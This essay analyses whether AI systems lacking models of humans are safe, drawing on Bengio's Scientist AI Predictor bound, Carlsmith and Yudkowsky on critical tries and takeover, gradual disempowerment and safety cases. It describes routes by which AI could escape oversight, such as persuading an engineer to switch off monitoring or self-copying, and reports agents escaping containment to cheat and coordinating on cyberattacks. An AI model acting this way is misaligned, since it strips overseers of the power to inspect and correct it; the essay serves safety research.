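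People give more control to systems that have performed well, so a good record raises the stakes of the first failure. Axelrod's model leaves this out, because it treats the stakes as independent of anything the user of the resource does. The larger the increase in control, the more likely it is that a new kind of exploit will first work when a lot depends on it, even if the system doesn't know that anything has changed. Overseers can reduce this risk by increasing control gradually. Axelrod pointed out that countries sometimes write treaties this way, dividing a military withdrawal into stages so that no stage is important enough to be worth a betrayal.

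## Does a catastrophe require sustained deception?

Step 4 of the vigilance argument is the claim that serious harm requires sustained deception, which must succeed many times against people who may be learning. This treats every catastrophe like a withdrawal in stages, in which no single betrayal gains much.

There are good reasons to accept step 4. An AI takeover would presumably need money, computers and the help or silence of many people, any of whom might notice something. A local deception also leaves most of the world functioning. The Arup fraud took money from one company, and people repaired much of the damage NotPetya caused.

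Learning makes long deceptions very unlikely. Suppose an exploit has a 30 per cent chance of working the first time, and people learn enough from each use to halve its chance of working again. If a catastrophe needs ten successes in a row, the chance is about 2 in 10¹⁹, compared with about 1 in 170,000 if people never learned. But if the catastrophe needs only one success, the chance is 30 per cent however fast people learn. Steps 2 and 3 therefore offer a great deal of protection if step 4 is true and very little if it is false.

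The most developed defence of something like step 4 comes from researchers who do not want to keep AI ignorant of people at all.

### A predictor with nothing to gain

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world from observations instead of acting in it to reach goals. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions. People could use the system for research, or to check the actions of more dangerous AI agents before allowing them. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads this work, is scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing the system. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes agency as depending on how much a system can do, how far it pursues goals and how intelligent it is. LawZero hopes to increase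 intelligence while limiting the other two.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument that training is unlikely to make this kind of system dangerous. The system's core is the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Developers train it towards the Bayesian posterior, the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from some prior beliefs and updating them correctly on all the data.

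The training data separate facts from claims. Measurements, program outputs and proofs count as facts, while nearly everything else is recorded as something somebody said. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society's website said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, but would not state this as a fact. The Predictor then has to explain why people say things, and Bengio and colleagues hope this will stop it from imitating people.

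Training also never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger of a forecaster making its own predictions come true with the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to predict the result. He could predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly. A Predictor that learns only from a fixed set of past data gains nothing by doing this.

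Finally, a separate program, the guardrail, decides whether to release each answer. It uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing the answer, compared with withholding it, would raise the odds of a harm the designers specified in advance. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would, but also a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the guardrail withholds it.

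The Predictor models humans, probably very well, because it has to predict liars, schemers and its own users. Kumar and Garrabrant would keep a system from learning what it needs to manipulate people, whereas Bengio and colleagues let it learn this but try to remove any reason to use it. Step 1 of the vigilance argument is therefore false of the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues' argument also does not require anyone to learn from being fooled, unlike steps 2 and 3. It shares with the vigilance argument only the idea behind step 4, that the harms in question require many wrong answers.

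### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of the named harm by more than a set amount, compared with withholding every answer. They prove that

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Both terms depend on the Predictor's loss, a score for how far its answers are from the Bayesian posterior. The Predictors that could result from random starting settings are sorted into narrow bands of similar loss. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase the dangerous fraction within a band. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000 (both invented), the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

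The proof is short. At any point in training, the dangerous fraction of each band is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall chance is an average over the bands, so it cannot exceed this bound either. The hard part is showing that C_bad and R_shell are small, and Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can compute either directly in practice.

They expect C_bad to be small because nothing in the training signal favours dangerous Predictors. This reason does not apply to systems that learn from rewards for results. Bengio's blog post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes recent incidents in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks. If training favours such behaviour, its rarity among random systems may not matter much. For example, if R_shell were 10⁻²⁰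 but training multiplied it by 10¹⁸, the bound would allow a 1 per cent chance.

They argue that R_shell should be small because the Predictor would have to make many particular mistakes that fit together. In their example, the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to many initially healthy users. The chatbot could do this only gradually, over many turns of conversation, and the Predictor would have to judge each harmful turn safe. Suppose this takes 100 mistakes for each of 100 users, or 10,000 in all, and that in any band 1 per cent of Predictors make any given mistake. If the mistakes were independent, the fraction of Predictors that made all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

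The theorem does not assume that the Predictors' errors are independent. R_shell is the actual fraction of Predictors that are dangerous, whatever makes their errors occur together. Bengio and colleagues offer the 1 per cent only as an illustration.

### How many errors does a catastrophe take?

The probability is as low as 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ almost entirely because the harm is assumed to need 10,000 errors. The table keeps the chance of each error at 1 per cent and varies the number of errors needed. The last column is for a case in which any one of 1,000 separate sets of errors could cause the harm.

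| Errors needed | Chance of one particular set | Chance of at least one of 1,000 sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 99.996% |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 10⁻¹⁹⁹⁹⁷ |

If a catastrophe required ten errors, a designer could be wrong about nearly everything else and still be safe, but if one error is enough, a system that answers 1,000 dangerous questions is almost certain to get at least one of them wrong.

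It also matters whether the harm needs particular errors or just enough of them. A Predictor that has a 1 per cent chance of making each of 10,000 errors will make about 100 of them. If any ten were enough to cause the harm, the harm would be almost certain. The chatbot example is reassuring because all 10,000 judgements would have to be wrong for the harm to occur.

Errors with a common cause should count as fewer than they seem. Suppose one Predictor in a million in some band has picked up the idea that a conversation is safe as long as the user claims to feel better. That misconception might lead it to misjudge all 10,000 turns, in which case at least one Predictor in a million is dangerous. This is the same problem as the simulator that misled both the program designing aircraft parts and the inspector. Bengio and colleagues reply that the loss should penalise a systematic misconception,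 since it will usually conflict with the Predictor's other answers. In an appendix, they base their estimate on the effective number of *independent* deviations that must occur together. They also warn that their estimate of rarity gets weaker if the loss hardly penalises the harmful errors.

The number of independent errors needed for a catastrophe depends on facts about the world, such as how many people have to agree before a missile launch or how many tests a new microbe must pass. It cannot be determined by analyzing the AI system alone, and Bengio and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They restrict their argument to harms that are unlikely to result from a single mistaken prediction, and to cases where either many errors or very large ones are necessary. They exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has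 no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the work, likewise says that the argument does not by itself cover "one-off honest mistakes". The theorem therefore cannot support step 4, because step 4 is one of its assumptions.

The exclusion covers the microbe that kills shellfish after forty days. If the data contain no evidence of such a delay, the Bayesian posterior gives the microbe a low chance of doing harm, and so does a perfect Predictor, so the guardrail approves the design. The Predictor is not dangerous under the paper's definition, because the definition measures harm by the posterior's estimate rather than by what actually happens.

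Random mistakes may become relatively more common. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of AI models' error was random, varying between attempts at the same task, and how much was consistent. The effect of model size on the random share depended on the experiment, but in several settings larger and more capable models had a larger random share. Hägele and colleagues expect that future AIs will sometimes cause industrial accidents but will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If so, 10,000 coordinated errors are even less of a worry than Bengio and colleagues suggest, and a single bad error at the wrong moment is a greater worry.

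Other theoretical work tries to make single errors less likely. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, studied a system that learns by copying a person. Existing theory covered environments that restart, like a game in which a mistake spoils only one round. Where nothing restarts, one mistake during learning can lead to completely different events. Their learner is designed to underestimate how likely the person is to take each action, and with the remaining probability it asks the person what to do. It asks less often as it learns.

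*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) limits the chance of harm from each decision, so the limit applies whether a catastrophe takes one error or many. For each theory of the world under consideration, the system multiplies the theory's current probability by the chance of harm the theory predicts. It then divides the largest result by δ × P, where P is the true theory's initial probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm stays at or below this figure at every step.

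Suppose δ is 5 per cent, the system initially gave the true theory a probability of 10 per cent, and the largest product is one in a million. Then the chance of harm is at most 1 in 5,000. If the initial probability was instead one in a million, the formula gives a limit of 20, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. This approach therefore protects against a single catastrophic error only if the system gave the true theory a fairly high probability from the beginning.

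### Turning off the monitoring

One harm Bengio and colleagues discuss is escape from human oversight, in which a system acts to meaningfully reduce people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down, for example by copying itself to an outside server or persuading operators to disable monitoring. They think this requires a coordinated pattern of wrong safety judgements across many queries or users.

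That is plausible for an AI copying itself to a server, which takes access, storage and a connection that nobody notices. It is less clear for persuading operators. Suppose one engineer at a laboratory can turn off the monitoring. He asks the Predictor how likely it is that anything will go wrong if he turns it off overnight for maintenance. It answers 0.1 per cent when the right answer is 20 per cent. The guardrail then queries the same Predictor on whether releasing this answer could lead to harm, and the Predictor underestimates that risk too. The engineer receives the answer and turns off the monitoring.

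This takes two errors, but both concern the same hazard, so they may amount to a single error. If each has a 1 per cent chance, the chance of both ranges from 1 in 10,000 if they are independent to 1 in 100 if they always occur together.

Bengio and colleagues could reply that one night without monitoring does not meaningfully reduce anybody's control, because the engineer can turn it back on in the morning. For a catastrophe, something else has to go wrong during the night. If the guardrail is still running, that probably takes more errors. But if the engineer turned off the guardrail too, nothing checks the later errors, so the first error has reduced the number that the catastrophe needs.

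The number of errors a catastrophe would require depends more on the laboratory's rules than on anything inside the Predictor. If two people with separate sources of information had to approve the shutdown, and the monitoring restarted automatically after an hour, many errors would probably be necessary, as Bengio and colleagues assume.

*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) models an AI that can affect the world only through its answers to questions and that gets the most reward for escaping. It assumes that at least one possible answer would eventually lead the AI's controllers to release it. The paper also mentions informal experiments in which a person played the AI and tried to talk a supervisor into letting it out, and succeeded surprisingly often.

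The two assumptions are compatible. An answer that would free the oracle may exist, and a system rewarded for escaping would search for it, but a Predictor with no such reward would be very unlikely to produce it by chance. So there is good reason not to worry much about a Predictor stumbling on a brilliant speech. The engineer, however, needed only an answer that was too low. That is a much more ordinary mistake, and people who are used to accurate answers will probably act on it.

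### Catastrophes that build up slowly

Some harms might not require a large error, because small risks add up. Suppose the odds of some harm start at one to a million, and each answer that the guardrail releases multiplies them by 1.01. No sensible guardrail would withhold an answer over so small an increase. But if the increases compound, after 1,000 answers the odds are about 21,000 times higher, and the chance of harm is about 2 per cent. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap and say that developers must check or assume that the whole sequence of answers stays within the risk limit, perhaps by giving the system a total risk budget.

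Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without a sudden takeover or AI systems coordinating to seek power. They think economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because these systems need people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. A company therefore has to please people to sell to them, and a government that depends on their taxes has a reason to listen to them.

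If AI did most of the work, much of this pressure would disappear. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. People could still vote, strike and boycott, but strikes would achieve less, and boycotts would have less effect because people would have less money to spend. Losing influence in one area would also make it harder to keep in others, because companies that gained from replacing workers could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

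An exploit that fails within hours would hardly matter to a process like this, so the defender of step 4 can fairly count it as a kind of catastrophe that one brief deception could not cause. However, the process does not need sustained deception either. Kulveit and colleagues think people might notice what was happening and still not stop it, since companies that kept people in charge would lose out to those that did not. In the milder version of their scenario, people even get richer while their influence shrinks. Steps 2 and 3 depend on deception harming the people deceived, but in this process no harm appears until late.

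*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional process with many agents and no single defining event. Keeping models of humans out of one AI system, or even most AI systems, would do little to prevent it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. This matters because a process that takes decades gives people many chances to interrupt it. Kulveit and colleagues would say that these chances are not enough, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

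*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the usual view, which Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, AI would destroy humanity or its prospects in an abrupt, large-scale event. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh imagines a 2040 in which fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs. Even a modest shock could cause a society that fragile to collapse.

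A brief deception could cause a catastrophe if the systems it affects have already become fragile. Suppose a power grid has 20 units of spare capacity, and a false safety report leads engineers to lose five of them for an hour. The grid keeps running. Ten years later, neglected repairs have reduced the spare capacity to four units, so the same hour-long loss causes a blackout. Hospitals and banks can also no longer manage without power for a few days, as they once could.

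This catastrophe required only one error from the system that made the false report, because other systems and people had already made the rest. The number of errors required from any one system can therefore fall over time, even if that system does not change, and it can rise again when people repair the grid. The calculation for the chatbot counts only one Predictor's errors, and Bengio and colleagues leave for future work whether their result holds when several Predictors interact.

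## When does one failure leave no chance to learn?

After a blackout, the engineers who repair the power grid can find out which report misled them and check the next one more carefully. Steps 2 and 3 of the vigilance argument depend on overseers being able to do the same after a deception. They have to survive it, learn from it, and keep enough power to act on what they learn. If the deception kills them or permanently takes away their control, it doesn't matter how fast they would have learned.

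### The first critical try

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, centred his case for pessimism about AI on the claim that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". Alignment means making an AI system reliably act as people want, and the first critical try is the first occasion on which a failure would be too severe to learn from. *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky imagines that people could go back four years and try again every time an AGI destroyed everything. He thinks that within a hundred years they would work out which ideas succeed, and that most of the danger comes from being unable to go back.

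He made the same point more bluntly in the *Time* magazine article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), writing that after a failed first attempt at building superhuman AI, "you do not get to learn from your mistakes, because you are dead".

### A lander and a line of forts

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with examples from engineering and war. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly every mental task.) One example is Viking 1, a NASA lander that had been working on Mars for six years. Nobody could go to Mars to repair it, so its engineers had designed it to accept new software by radio. On 11 November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive further updates.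 The engineers tried to work out where the antenna was pointing, but never regained contact.

Yudkowsky argues that being able to correct mistakes doesn't remove the underlying danger, because a mistake can disable the means of correcting it. The engineers at NASA survived and knew roughly what had gone wrong, but couldn't act on that knowledge. An engineer who turns off an AI system's monitoring because of a wrong answer runs the same kind of risk.

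His other main example is the Maginot Line, the expensive chain of forts that France began building along its borders in 1929. French commanders defended the forested Ardennes lightly because they calculated that a German army would need at least three days to cross it, and probably a week, which would give French troops time to arrive. In May 1940 the Germans, protected by aircraft, got through faster, and France fell. The commanders had been wrong for years, but their mistake did no harm until the invasion, which exposed it within days and left them no time to build a better line.

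Yudkowsky argues that a project can consist of many small attempts, most of them recoverable, and still be impossible to repeat as a whole. He is replying to an imagined French official in 1929, who denies that the country has only one try because it will fight many battles and will not fall as soon as one soldier does. A shoe company can design a bad shoe and then a better one, but it usually gets one chance to succeed before its money runs out.

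This bears on the vigilance argument. When reviewers catch hidden maintenance costs in one transit design after another, each catch is good evidence that people can detect that exploit, but it doesn't show that they could recover if an exploit succeeded on a decision they couldn't undo.

The historical example is weaker than it looks. One commenter on the essay cites historians who say French planners built the Maginot Line to push a German attack into Belgium, because they preferred one decisive battle there to another war of attrition. The line worked as intended, but France lost the battle. Another commenter points out that Germany also had only one try at its plan, and succeeded. Having only one try does not determine the chance of failure, which depends on how hard the task is and how closely earlier tests resembled it.

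### Four ways to hold a decisive advantage

Carlsmith makes a similar point about drinking from a bottle of water. A sip is a critical try because, if the water contained deadly poison, the drinker could not learn from the mistake. Nobody worries, because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes get very difficult things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. Carlsmith thinks the real worry about AI is that such practice might not work, and he treats this as separate from the claim that there will be a critical try at all.

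Carlsmith ties the critical try to the moment when AI first has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to disempower humanity. He holds that a group of AIs can have this advantage as well as a single one. Until that moment, people are safe because AI systems could not take over, and afterwards their safety depends on AI systems choosing not to. He distinguishes four types of decisive strategic advantage, according to how many AI agents would have to act and how close together in time.

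| Type | What would lead to disaster | Prospects for preventing AIs from ever having it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent tries to take over and needs no help from other AIs | Possible, if the rest of the world stays strong enough compared with each system |
| Coordination | A set of agents that are able to coordinate all try together | Harder, because people may need some AIs to restrain others |
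| Short-term correlation | A set of agents all seek power within a short period, without coordinating | Harder still, because stopping the agents from coordinating is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | A set of agents all seek power over a long period, without coordinating | Easier than the short-term type, because people have more time to notice and correct each attempt |

An example with invented numbers shows why time helps. Suppose people need 60 days to recover from one AI system that escapes their control, and could not recover from two at once. If two systems escape at random moments in the same year, the chance that the second escapes before people have recovered from the first is about 30 per cent. Over ten years, the chance is about 3 per cent. Learning to recover in 30 days would reduce the one-year chance from about 30 per cent to about 16 per cent, in line with the vigilance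 argument.

The calculation assumes that the two escapes are independent, but Carlsmith gives reasons to doubt this. A war or a natural disaster could give many agents an opportunity at the same time. One agent's visible attempt could also prompt others to join in before people recovered.

AI systems that know nothing about people could also fail together, simply because copies of a system share its faults. If grid operators in thirty countries use the same software and it wrongly classifies overloaded lines as safe in severe cold, one cold winter could bring down many grids in the same week. No copy has to seek power or know that the others exist, so this isn't strictly one of Carlsmith's four types. It is closer to a scenario he quotes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in which a local shock pushes some automated systems outside the conditions they were trained for, and their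 failures worsen the shock until people can no longer recover.

Carlsmith does not think a decisive strategic advantage is inevitable. He wants people to keep power widely distributed and continually improve defensive technology, so that no single AI system can ever take over the world. To keep groups of AIs from gaining this advantage, people could also rely more on tools that are not agents and whose properties they can verify, and cut off the channels that AIs would need to coordinate. He is fairly pessimistic about keeping this up if development continues without a break, and he warns that people might not know when a critical try is happening.

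One of his closing remarks is that a developer who avoids disaster by relying on a claim about what an AI cannot do is, in a sense, making a critical try with respect to that claim. This applies to the vigilance argument, which rests on such a claim. Overseers who rely on that claim to run a very powerful system may not get a chance to correct it if it is wrong.

### Is Yudkowsky making two claims or one?

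In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano responds to Yudkowsky's argument from the same year, saying that Yudkowsky often conflates two claims. Christiano accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. He rejects the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures, because researchers can already study small-scale models of alignment failures and work toward standards for understanding AI systems that they cannot yet meet. His own worry is that developers can make valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it before they build AGI. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder scientifically.

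Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that people could gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, so the charge does not match what he literally wrote. In the comments on the 2026 essay, one reader who reread the 2022 text called Christiano's version a mild exaggeration, because Yudkowsky had been extremely negative about how much such information would help. Another defended Yudkowsky by comparing the dispute to a painter asking whether she will sell enough paintings to pay the rent, and argued that reminding her that selling paintings brings in money does not answer her question.

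Sam Marks, whose earlier criticism had come up in the discussion, then restated his view that there is some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe at every level of AI capability, and that people can substantially reduce it by preparing with weaker systems. This preparation includes doing alignment research on those systems, getting them to do useful research, and making the world harder to attack. Marks thinks Yudkowsky accounts poorly for it. He saw the disagreement as quantitative and said the essay had not changed his mind.

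Yudkowsky's replies in the comments narrow his claim. When someone suggested that by a one-try problem he meant one where earlier evidence is nearly worthless, he answered "No!" He said the Maginot Line differs from ordinary policing because the country falls if the line fails, and that it would still differ if warfare changed no faster than crime. He agreed that deflecting a giant asteroid would be a one-try problem. He doubted that global warming would kill everyone, but thought that turning the planet into something like Venus would be irretrievable.

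These answers settle the charge of confusion, at least for the 2026 essay. Whether people can learn enough beforehand remains open, and Yudkowsky relies mainly on analogies to address that question. He says that lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they would be honest with a billion, because the borrower can work out when stealing would be worthwhile. An AI in a safe test is in a similar position if it can tell that it could not take over.

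That analogy has less force for a system without human models, which would not be trying to reassure anyone, so its tests should be more informative. They can still mislead without any deception, because conditions in testing differ from conditions in use. For example, the reviewers who watched their shellfish for thirty days got accurate results, but only for that period.

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), a review of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Kraus says the book does not make clear why there should be a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first AI powerful enough to be a point of no return. If capability rises in small steps, what people learn at one step should mostly apply to the next. But small steps make later ones safer only when an early step would reveal the danger. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gives the example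 of people who fear that a nuclear weapon of a certain size would ignite the atmosphere. Setting off one a tenth as large, and then one a fifth as large, wouldn't help them much.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, suggested in the same discussion that being a "first" try is a matter of degree. Launching the first rocket ever to leave the atmosphere is clearly a first try, but launching astronauts in a capsule identical to ten that have already flown hardly is. People can make a future try less of a first by testing in conditions very close to the real ones, and less critical by adding layers of monitoring and redundancy so that a failure is survivable.

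Kokotajlo also expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI may build the next. Two independent tries, each with a one-in-three chance of failing, give a 56 per cent chance of at least one failure. Another commenter noted that if the tries never end, the risk of each has to shrink quickly. If the chance of failing on try n is 1 in n + 1, the chance of surviving 1,000 tries is only 1 in 1,001. If the chance of failing is 1 in (n + 1)² instead, the chance of surviving never falls below a half. Marks and Kokotajlo both expect the series to end, either in catastrophe or when AI systems can reliably align their own successors.

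### Could technical work alone be enough?

A system without models of humans would be worth building only if it could still do important work, and its proponents expect that it could. Under Arbital's proposal to restrict models of minds, the AI could still achieve some "pivotal" things, meaning ones that change the course of events. *Task-directed AGI*, also from Arbital, says such a system might be able to invent and deploy nanotechnology, machines built on the scale of molecules. A system that could do that would also have the technical ability to make a mistake that changes the course of events.

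Yudkowsky's 2022 passage lists several ways an AI could reach a dangerous level, which require different amounts of knowledge about people. An AI that treats people as "manipulable machinery" needs a very good model of them. An AI that gets onto the internet without permission and pays somebody to assemble dangerous ingredients needs at least a crude one. An AI that breaks into computers and builds a smarter AI on them mostly needs to understand software, as the NotPetya attackers did. An AI that people have explicitly authorised to build molecular machines may need only their approval.

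The last case fits a single brief deception best. Suppose a system trained only on physics and chemistry designs a molecular machine that copies itself to clean up polluted soil. In every test, the machines stop copying when a certain chemical runs out. But the design was selected for winning approval, and it can also use a common mineral, too slowly for any test to show. The reviewers approve the machines because they falsely believe that copying will always stop without the chemical. Once released, the machines can keep spreading even if the reviewers discover their mistake.

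The system in this example has no decisive strategic advantage. It has no plan, and the machines would keep copying themselves even if someone switched it off the day after the approval. So a failure can end learning even when the AI could not take over if it tried. It can also do so with no AI involved. Carlsmith gives the example of a science experiment near a supervolcano, which would be a critical try if there were any chance of it setting off an eruption that killed everyone.

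There is decent evidence that this would be difficult. Kraus doubts that a superhuman AI, especially a moderately superhuman one, could quickly invent self-copying microscopic factories. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would get more out of existing data and simulations and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. If Kraus is right, the system would need many experiments first, and people would see the results of most of them. Christiano thinks that in almost every field, checking a proposal is much easier than coming up with it. That makes the soil machines less likely to pass review, though the argument is weaker once the design has been selected for approval and so fits the tests.

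Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has studied how an AI might kill everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he argues that it would not be easy. The Sociable reports that RAND considered three routes, including nuclear war and the deliberate release of gases that would heat the Earth until nobody could live on it. By its account, every route requires an AI with four things:

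- the objective of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help and do not detect it

Vermeer told ConsumerAffairs, in *RAND Scientist*, that an AI without all four would fail.

This is the best evidence for the defender. A system that cannot model people would have great difficulty meeting the fourth requirement for as long as an extinction plan would take, and it probably wouldn't aim for extinction anyway. If RAND is right, step 4 is close to true for deliberate extinction.

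RAND's analysis applies less to accidents, because an accident needs no objective, and no concealment once it is under way. An accident would also have to be extraordinarily thorough to kill everyone, since nobody would be directing it towards the survivors. But an accident, or a system that people cannot switch off, could end human control over events without killing everyone. Yudkowsky and RAND both concentrate on extinction, but the vigilance argument fails well before that point.

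### Survivors who cannot use what they learn

Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), notes that some people who estimate the odds of AI "doom" mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. The difference matters for the vigilance argument because only extinction leaves no one to learn from the failure.

Some survivors of a collapse would probably know what had gone wrong, but they might be unable to fix it, like the Viking engineers, who could explain their failure but had no working antenna. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay preferred to call such situations irreversible rather than one-shot. The founders of a failed company can start again, but without the money they spent or the reputation they lost. Survivors without electricity, laboratories or working governments could also try again, but the task would be harder and they would have fewer resources.

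A failure can also be catastrophic even if the survivors stay in control and learn from it. Suppose that in 1979 a president had believed the false attack on NORAD's screens and ordered a launch, and that enough governments had survived to learn from the war. They would surely have rebuilt their warning systems and never again trusted a single screen. Steps 2 and 3 would have worked perfectly, but they would not have undone the deaths. This counts against step 4 without assuming extinction or superintelligence, because a false belief lasting only minutes would have been enough to cause a catastrophe by any ordinary standard.

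Whether anyone can still learn from a failure also depends on how widely people use a system before its fault appears. Yudkowsky points out that a lost space probe can be final for a scientist who has staked a career on it, but not for humanity, which can build another. Similarly, a country that poisons its coast with a badly tested microbe cannot undo the damage, but its neighbours can refuse the microbe. If the fault takes forty days to appear and the neighbours wait two months, they will see it in time. If they all release the microbe in the same week, no country will learn of the fault in time to avoid the damage.

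## What would have to be added for the argument to be a guarantee?

The neighbours who wait two months before using the microbe are protected by their own rule, which would work whatever the AI system knew about people. The vigilance argument has no such rule. It covers what the system knows and how overseers learn, but not what people are allowed to do with the system's output while they still believe something false. Engineers in other dangerous industries have to cover both when they argue that a system is safe.

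### What a safety case has to show

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, and lists cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings among the fields that now use them. Engineers identify the hazards, decide how much risk is acceptable, and argue from evidence that the design and its surroundings keep the risk below that level. "Acceptably safe" is weaker than a guarantee in the everyday sense. It also applies only to the stated use, so a program that designs microbes could have a good safety case for a sealed laboratory and none for the open sea.

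*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to advanced AI and describes four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent it from causing one, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers vouch for its safety. The vigilance argument is of the first kind because it rests on what a system cannot do.

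Feakins and colleagues think that much of the AI work falls short of what safety engineers expect. Developers tend to argue that a finished system is safe because tests found no dangerous capability. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and that tests, such as bird strike tests, are only one part of the argument. They also criticise a published template for basing the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack directly on evidence, without explaining how the evidence supports it. It would be the same mistake to certify a system as ignorant of people because it had failed a theory of mind test. The certifier would still have to explain why failing that test means the system cannot learn what its reviewers overlook.

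Engineers also have to keep revising a proper safety case, from development until they retire the system. This is awkward for the vigilance argument because corrections can teach a system about its reviewers. Overseers would therefore have to recheck the first premise after every round of training.

All this could produce only paperwork. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely rubber-stamps a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a similar complaint and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development.

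### Four claims of rising strength

People who say that a system without human models is safer could mean any of four things, and each needs more support than the one before.

| Claim | What it needs | Does the vigilance argument supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer kinds of deception | The system cannot predict what its overseers will believe | Yes, for systems where step 1 is true |
| Shorter windows | The same, and overseers who notice exploits and learn from them | Yes, on average, for exploits that people can notice |
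| Bounded loss per window | A ceiling on the harm per hour, on how long it can continue, and on any irreversible step | No |
| No catastrophe | A bound on each loss, and a limit on how many losses can add up | No |

To guarantee bounded loss, the argument would need a limit on the longest window, because a shorter average isn't enough. Overseers who usually catch an exploit in nine hours will sometimes take three days, and the bound has to hold then too. The argument would also need limits on the rate of harm and on the harm from an irreversible step, since learning shortens the window but limits neither.

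Bounding each loss is still not enough to rule out catastrophe. Suppose a loss of 500 units would be catastrophic, and strict rules limit the loss in any one city to 1 unit. If 1,000 cities run copies of the same system and the same fault appears in all of them in the same week, the total can reach 1,000 units. The limit has to apply to the combined loss from all systems that can fail together, so in practice some cities have to adopt the system first while the others wait.

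Rules that impose delays, size limits, checks using different evidence, or approval by a second person could supply the missing bound. Banks, stock exchanges and armed forces have used all of these, with uneven results.

### Delay before an irreversible act

The simplest protection is to wait between approving an act and carrying it out, so that people have time to discover their mistake. How much a delay helps depends on how quickly they would discover it.

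Suppose detection takes nine hours on average, roughly what Oest and colleagues found for phishing attacks, and that the times are exponentially distributed. This means that in every hour the chance of noticing is the same, however many hours have already passed. The chance that people still believe the falsehood after t hours is then

e^(−t/9)

A 24-hour delay misses about 7 per cent of falsehoods (e^(−2.67)), and a 72-hour delay misses about 0.03 per cent (e^(−8)).

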